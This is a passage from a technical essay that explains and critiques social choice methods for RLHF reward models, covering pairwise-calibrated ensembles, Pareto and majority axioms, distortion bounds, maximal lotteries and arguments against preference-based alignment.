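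They used best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes many responses and a reward model picks the best, instead of training language models on the eight rewards. They generated 100 responses to each of 50 prompts and compared how the reward models ranked them. The rankings differed, especially outside the Reddit dataset. But noisy scoring would also make rankings differ, so a low correlation does not show that the models reflect different values.

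The sample answers leave the same doubt. On the question of whether the Bible is based on facts, all five models shown favour cautious, neutral answers that differ mainly in length and emphasis. On a question about the most difficult sport, the first and fifth models choose the same response. Halpern and colleagues picked these prompts as illustrations and present the differences as variations within a reasonable range. Wu and Bodhwani suggest harder tests for models of this kind, such as whether the same components reappear when researchers resample the data and whether people agree with the components' labels.

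Theorem 4 addresses whether an ensemble that fits the collected comparisons will also fit new ones. With only a few votes per pair, even a perfect ensemble can look wrong, because four people from an evenly divided population will often split three to one. But this noise adds the same amount to every ensemble's expected error, so it doesn't change which ensemble is best. The theorem then limits how far the measured error can be from the expected error. This bound tightens with more comparisons and loosens with more, or more flexible, reward models, but it is far too loose to explain these experiments. For eight linear reward functions on 4,096 features, the width of Llama-3-8B's final layer, a separate calculation shows that the bound gives no useful limit with fewer than roughly 40 million comparisons. The results on unseen prompts are much better evidence that the fit carries over to new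 comparisons.

### Does the outlier theorem exclude anything?

A calibrated ensemble might still contain a reward model that most people would find appalling. Halpern and colleagues measure this with a *disagreement score* Φ, the chance that a reward model and a random annotator disagree about a random pair. They compare it with Φ_min, the lowest score that any reward model could achieve. For a chosen multiple *c* of at least 2 (β in the paper), a model is an outlier if

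$$\Phi > c\,\Phi_{\min} + (c+1)\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

By Theorem 3, outliers hold at most 1/(*c* − 1) of the total weight. Removing the models that differ most from the ensemble's predictions eliminates every outlier and leaves an error of at most (√ε + 1/(*c* − 1))². This step requires no further votes from people.

The agreement rates in the four datasets can be used to check how much this excludes, though the paper does not include this calculation. On every pair, a reward model matches either the majority or the minority, so its disagreement score must lie between the average minority share and the average majority share. The last column uses the most inclusive permitted multiple, *c* = 2, and the error of 0.031 that Theorem 2 guarantees for eight models.

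| Dataset | Lowest possible score | Highest possible score | Score needed to be an outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 0.37 | 0.63 | 1.27 |
| PersonalLLM | 0.24 | 0.76 | 1.01 |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

No reward model could count as an outlier on any of these datasets, even if it sided with the minority every time. A larger *c* only raises the threshold for being an outlier. Even with perfect calibration, no model could be an outlier on MultiPref, and the theorem could at best limit outliers to about half the weight on PersonalLLM and HelpSteer2 and about a quarter on Reddit TL;DR. The theorem becomes useful when people mostly agree and the ensemble is already very accurate, which is not the situation that motivates the method.

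The score also measures unpopularity across all pairs, not harm. A reward model that agrees with most people about summaries and recipes but prefers dangerous answers to a few prompts would have a low score.

### Three ways to use the ensemble

Developers could train a separate language model on each reward model, but they would still have to decide what a user sees. Halpern and colleagues adapt their options for this decision from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes three ways an AI system can be pluralistic.

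*Overton pluralism* means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. An ensemble system would query every model, then either show the answers side by side or merge them into one statement. This suits advice and policy discussions. Sorensen and colleagues warn that somebody must decide which answers are reasonable, and that a poor decision creates false balance. A side-by-side display makes little use of the ensemble's weights, because it gives a view held by 5% of people as much room as one held by 60%. Merging the answers brings back the aggregation problem that the ensemble was meant to avoid.

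*Steerable pluralism* means following a chosen perspective faithfully. The system would select the reward model that best matches a user's stated preferences, as a personal assistant might. But anonymous training produces reward models without labels, so developers would have to work out afterwards which perspective each one reflects, if it reflects any. PAL, a method that learns personalised reward functions, can adapt to a new user from a few examples, according to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026). Halpern and colleagues avoid creating a model for every person, partly because they worry that extreme personalisation would create echo chambers.

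*Distributional pluralism* means giving each answer as often as the population would. The system would pick a reward model at random according to the weights, which could keep stories or images varied over many requests. This form of pluralism matches pairwise calibration most closely. However, Sorensen and colleagues point out that such a system repeats harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and that someone has to choose the population.

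Pairwise calibration also does not guarantee the right proportions when there are more than two possible answers. In the earlier example of two evenly divided populations, an ensemble that copies the first population would choose A half of the time and one that copies the second would never choose it, yet both are perfectly calibrated to the same votes. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data cannot determine the right proportions, and suggest asking people to rank several responses or pick the best of a larger set.

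They also don't recommend the method for every subject. On highly contested or sensitive questions, they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than an answer that reflects the population's views, although refusing too often makes a system less useful and wording that seems neutral can hide a bias. The method would therefore not be used in some of the cases where people's values differ most, perhaps including the earlier question about assisted dying.

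### From majorities to proportional representation

In 2024, Ge and colleagues wanted one ranking that respects unanimous preferences and, where possible, majorities. Pairwise calibration instead uses a set of rankings to represent minority preferences in proportion to how common they are. Shapira, who worked on both papers, and co-authors Xiong and Singh call the usual single reward model a "single majoritarian compromise". That description is a little loose, since Bradley-Terry fitting can overrule a majority.

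The two aims are compatible when calibration is perfect. If everyone prefers one response to another, every model in a perfectly calibrated ensemble must rank it higher, because any exception would lower the predicted share below 100%. The weights also show which response the majority prefers in each pair, so a designer who needs a single ranking can still apply a voting rule to the ensemble. When calibration is only approximate, a model with a small weight can reverse a unanimous preference while adding little calibration error.

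Proportional representation is new to Micha's work on AI, but Micha has studied it in other settings. Micha's *Publications* page includes a 2020 paper on proportionally fair clustering and a 2025 paper on proportional representation in sortition, the random selection of citizens for panels. A talk announcement from SLMath, a mathematics institute in Berkeley, describes applying the principles of proportional clustering to sortition. The proof of Theorem 2 similarly represents a population by a few randomly chosen members.

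A small panel can miss small groups, though. Eight randomly chosen annotators have a 66% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 5% of the population. Pairwise calibration barely penalises this, since leaving out a 5% minority on a pair adds only 0.0025 to the squared error, compared with 0.16 for a 40% minority. Work on proportional clustering typically gives any sufficiently large group with similar preferences a claim to representation, but an average over all pairs doesn't guarantee that for any particular group.

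## What are the objections to judging reward models by axioms?

Theorists developed the axioms of social choice for elections, and reward models differ from elections in several ways. Critics question whether the theory applies to reward models, whether better models and data would fix the failures, and whether majorities, or even preferences, are the right thing to measure. The technical objections limit the case for axioms but don't refute most of it. The objection to preferences is more fundamental, because no better way of combining them would answer it.

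### From ballots to reward models

An election has a fixed list of candidates, and theorists usually assume that every voter ranks them all. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that RLHF annotators each compare only a few of the unlimited possible responses, often to prompts that developers picked by hand. The annotators may not resemble the public. An election only has to produce a winner, while a reward model must score responses that did not exist when the annotators gave their judgements.

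Linear social choice, the model in which rewards are weighted sums of features, deals with only some of this:

| Difference from an election | What linear social choice does about it |
|---|---|
| Responses are open-ended | Gives any response a score, because the weights apply to features |
| The output is a set of scores | Checks the order of the scores but ignores the gaps between them |
| The model must handle new prompts | Scores new prompts too, but the axioms cover only the original candidates |
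| Annotators compare only a few pairs | Assumes complete rankings |
| Annotators may be unrepresentative | Takes the annotators as given |

Dai and Fleisig still use axioms. They propose a similar model, in which each annotator weights the features of a text, and restate the axioms to cover unseen responses and unseen voters. In their version of unanimity, if everyone in the population prefers *a* to *b* by more than some margin, *a*'s reward must exceed *b*'s by more than that margin.

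Their version of majority rule changes the original more than they acknowledge, because it uses the average gap in reward instead of the number of people on each side. If two people favour *a* by one point each and a third favours *b* by three points, the average favours *b* even though the majority prefers *a*. Averaging everyone's weights would satisfy both restated axioms, but ordinary comparisons often don't reveal that average.

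Halpern and colleagues point out that people use the trained language model, not the reward model, and a reward model that satisfies an axiom need not produce a language model that does. Suppose everyone prefers *a* to *b*, and the reward model satisfies Pareto optimality by scoring *a* higher, but only by 0.1. With β at 10, training multiplies the odds of *a* against *b* by about 2.7. If the original model gave *b* ten times as often as *a*, the trained model still gives *b* almost four times as often.

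### Would a better model or better data fix it?

The original theorem concerns linear rewards, and its proof relies on six oddly placed candidates, so a more flexible reward model might correctly rank the two candidates on which everyone agrees.

Hollender and Kraiczy show that the problem persists with more flexible rewards, namely polynomials of any fixed degree *d*. For each *d*, they construct an election with *d*(*d* + 1) + 2 candidates (8 for degree 2, 112 for degree 10) in which Bradley-Terry fitting still violates both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency.

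In their example, two thirds of the voters want more of one feature and the rest want more of another. In every pair of candidates but one, a gain in the first feature comes with a larger loss in the second. A reward that falls as the total of the two features rises therefore ranks the candidates almost exactly as the majority does, and it can be scaled to match the split in the votes, so the polynomial's extra flexibility does not improve the fit. In the remaining pair, one candidate has slightly more of both features, so everyone prefers it, but the fitted model gives it the lower reward.

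Hollender and Kraiczy prove that neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two can also violate Pareto optimality, given suitable limits on the size of the parameters. They conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks and transformers. In each case they fix the reward model's size before choosing candidates on which it fails, so a larger model might handle those candidates correctly. But if the supply of possible responses is unlimited, no size chosen in advance is guaranteed to avoid violations. These results don't show how often violations occur in practice.

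Richer features can also expose disagreements that no reward model can fit. Suppose two thirds of people prefer response 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. A crude set of features might not distinguish 1 from 3. A richer set would, but no three scores can reproduce the cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides a reward model's error into information that the features discard and disagreement that no single score can reconcile. As features become richer, the first part shrinks and the paper's lower bound on the second rises. In the paper's experiments, total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. This result probably reflects a limit of training, since a richer set that keeps every distinction in a cruder set can always reproduce the cruder set's scores.

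The objection about odd data is better founded. Hollender and Kraiczy represent each comparison as the difference between the two candidates' features. If these differences cover all directions evenly and have the same length, fitting a linear reward satisfies Pareto optimality, provided that at least two voters have different priorities. This is because, with such balanced data, turning the fitted weights towards a voter's own weights always reduces that voter's share of the loss. If the fit reversed a unanimous preference, some adjustment would turn the weights towards every voter's at once and reduce the total loss, so it could not have been the best fit. Even with balanced data, the fitted reward can still violate pairwise majority consistency.

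Developers could make the lengths equal by rescaling, but covering all directions evenly is much harder. Llama-3-8B's final layer has 4,096 features, and Hollender and Kraiczy have not yet worked out how many comparisons would cover the directions evenly enough. Pareto optimality can also fail when the directions are covered evenly but the lengths vary. The result is more useful as a reason to examine which comparisons dominate a dataset than as a guarantee for existing datasets.

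### How often does everyone agree?

A reward model can violate Pareto optimality only when all annotators prefer one response to another, and Hollender and Kraiczy note that such unanimity becomes unlikely with many annotators. If each annotator independently has a 95% chance of preferring a response, ten annotators all prefer it about 60% of the time, but a hundred all prefer it only about 0.6% of the time.

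Halpern and colleagues accept that perfect unanimity is rare. They care about the axiom because a method that violates it ignores the strongest possible sign of agreement, which every standard voting rule respects. This is a reasonable test of a method's logic, but it gives developers little idea of how much harm a violation does in practice.

A stronger reply, from Hollender and Kraiczy, is that in constitutional AI a few written principles can act as the voters, as Conitzer and colleagues also suggested. Even if helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness agreed no more often than three coin flips, they would be unanimous on a quarter of all pairs of responses. The original counterexample needs only two weighted voters, so it covers this case. A response could be less helpful and more toxic than another and still receive the higher reward, which few people would defend, whatever they think of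 voting theory.

Nasipuri and colleagues tried to enforce several axioms directly. Their October 2026 method keeps the linear reward but lets each candidate have its own correction, or *slack*:

$$r(c) = \theta_1 x_{c,1} + \dots + \theta_d x_{c,d} + \varepsilon_c$$

A linear program minimizes the total slack needed for every unanimous and majority preference to hold by a fixed margin. If the majority preferences form a cycle, the method first drops enough of them to break it, but never drops a unanimous preference. The resulting rewards satisfy Pareto optimality, pairwise majority consistency and majority consistency. They also satisfy *Condorcet consistency*, which requires a response that beats every other by majority to come first. Unlike leximax Copeland, the method does not assume that a linear reward can reproduce each voter's ranking.

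Slack corrects the rewards of particular candidates only. In the earlier example with feature values of 0, 1 and 2, no linear reward can put the middle candidate first. A weight of 1 and a correction of 1.001 for the middle candidate put it first, with rewards of 0, 2.001 and 2. But a new response has no correction, so developers can score it only with the linear part, which may still violate the axioms. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore wrote a second program that also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. On a real dataset with labels from individual annotators, this reduced violations by about 16% compared with linear Bradley-Terry fitting, which is still far from guaranteeing the axioms for new responses.

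### One label per comparison

RLHF produces useful models even though, in theory, it fails basic axioms. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) try to resolve this conflict by looking at how developers collect data. Usually at most one annotator labels each comparison. They prove that, under this condition, RLHF satisfies both pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency.

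This doesn't contradict the theorem by Ge and colleagues, because the assumptions differ in two ways:

| | Ge and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Every voter ranks every candidate, so a pair can split two to one | One person labels a pair, so the recorded share is 0% or 100% |
| Rewards | A weighted sum of features | Any reward for any response |

With unrestricted rewards, Bradley-Terry fitting ranks responses by their average win rate. If every pair has exactly one label, this is the same as ranking them by the number of pairs they won, so a response that won all its pairs comes first. If the labels also contain no cycle, four responses will have 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, and the fitted ranking agrees with every label.

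But the "majority" on each pair is then one person. In the earlier colour example, three of the five people put blue first and two put red first. Suppose that for each pair, a developer picks one of the five at random to label it. Red always beats green and beats blue 40% of the time, so it wins both its pairs 40% of the time. Blue wins both its pairs only 36% of the time, and the other 24% of the time the labels form a cycle. In this calculation, which is not in the paper, the reward model follows the labels, but the labels often misrepresent the five people's preferences.

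Real reward models also share parameters across responses, so conflicting labels on two nearly identical pairs can act like a split vote on one pair, which brings back the original problem. Xiao and colleagues have explained why RLHF can respect the preferences in its data, but this is a weaker result than showing that it respects the preferences of the population.

When several annotators label a pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend keeping only the majority's choice. But Ge and colleagues proved that this doesn't guarantee Pareto optimality when rewards are linear.

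Pairwise majority consistency may rarely apply to large sets of responses. Xiao and colleagues cite a result from *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) that even with three annotators, the chance of a majority cycle approaches 100% as the number of responses grows. The axiom applies only when some ranking agrees with every majority, and a single cycle makes that impossible.

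### Strength of feeling and minority views

Rankings leave out how much people care, so a rule that satisfies axioms about rankings can still choose an option with a lower average benefit, as in the earlier Pell Grant example.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss directly. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and define *distortion* as the worst case of

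$$\frac{\text{highest achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility under the trained model}}$$

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means users could receive only a fifth of the available benefit. Gölz and colleagues assume that each person's choices follow that person's own Bradley-Terry model. The chance that someone chooses a response whose utility is higher than the alternative's by *u* is 1/(1 + *e*^(−η*u*)), so a larger η means more consistent choices.

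Inconsistent choices help here because they reveal something about how strong people's preferences are. Suppose 60% of users prefer leaving out the grant information by 0.1, while 40% prefer including it by 1. At η = 5, the first group's choices are close to random, and only about 38% of all choices favour leaving it out. At η = 50, almost everyone chooses consistently and the figure rises to about 60%, so the majority reverses even though the users and their interests are the same.

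Gölz and colleagues prove that some loss is unavoidable. For large η, no method can guarantee a distortion below about η/2 if each person supplies one comparison. When the new model doesn't have to stay close to the old one, RLHF follows the Borda count, which has a distortion of at least about η. If it must stay close, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η, or without limit if developers choose the comparison pairs in certain ways. These are worst-case results, not estimates for existing chatbots.

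Maximal lotteries achieve the best possible guarantee. Instead of picking one winner, this voting rule picks a probability distribution *p* over responses that no other distribution *q* can beat on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p,\; y' \sim q}\big[P(y \succ y') - P(y' \succ y)\big] \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } q$$

Here *P* is the share of people with the stated preference. In an evenly balanced three-way cycle, the rule returns each response a third of the time. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a model with RLHF on cyclic preferences, it always returned one arbitrary colour. Nash learning from human feedback applies the rule's idea to language models by training a model to do well against rival versions of itself. It keeps the η/2 guarantee even when the model must stay close to the original model.

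So a rule that respects majorities can also do well on average benefit, and the two standards conflict less than the objection suggests. But maximal lotteries do little for minorities. If 51% of people prefer one response to every alternative, the lottery always picks that response. Hollender and Kraiczy raise a similar doubt about pairwise majority consistency. With two groups of voters, it can force the reward model to follow the larger group completely, so a group's growth from 49% to 51% of voters reverses the outcome. They suggest a compromise between the groups may often be better.

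Population-proportional alignment, the approach in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, instead aims to give each group's favourite a probability that reflects the group's size. In the colour example, a maximal lottery would always choose blue, while a proportional rule would choose blue 60% of the time and red 40%. Pairwise data determine the exact group sizes here because nobody prefers green to red, at most 40% can put red first and at most 60% can put blue first. Usually the data leave a range of possible sizes. The method rejects majority axioms but is still axiomatic, since it treats proportionality as an axiom alongside Pareto optimality.

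Better data could reduce the loss from ignoring strength of feeling. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use the time people take to choose, on the theory that they decide faster when they care more. They prove that choices and times together can recover the average preference, even if each anonymous annotator makes only one choice. The method worked on simulated data and on a dataset of choices between rewards received at different times. It assumes that all annotators need the same amount of evidence before deciding. Standard datasets for language models don't record response times, and long answers would complicate the method further because annotators also need time to read them.

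### Are preferences the right input?

Every method so far starts from what people prefer. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that this is the wrong foundation, because people construct preferences from reasons and values, and a preference doesn't record the reasons behind it. A person may also have no settled preference between options that involve different values, such as kindness and candour. Forcing them to choose still produces a label, but it suggests a trade-off they never made.

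They also object that training methods confuse judgements made by a particular standard with overall preferences. An annotator who marks one answer as less harmful might still prefer the other overall. Adding up such judgements as if they were votes for what people want won't necessarily produce anything that is good for people or morally acceptable.

Dai and Fleisig mention evidence that annotators favour flattering and long answers. If every annotator preferred a flattering answer to an accurate one, even Pareto optimality would require the reward model to prefer the flattering one. Unanimity is a good guide only if annotators are judging what the developer wants to know.

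Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each AI system with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and have the people it affects negotiate those standards. They describe their paper as a broad critical review and research agenda, not a decisive argument for any one claim.

Social choice theory partly answers this objection, because people will disagree about what makes a good assistant and the agreed standards will sometimes conflict, so somebody still has to combine competing judgements. Treating principles as voters fits this alternative well, since each vote is a judgement about one standard instead of an overall preference. Pareto optimality is also easier to defend there, because an answer that is better by every agreed standard should score higher. But that defence depends on having the right standards, which an axiom about combining judgements can't supply.
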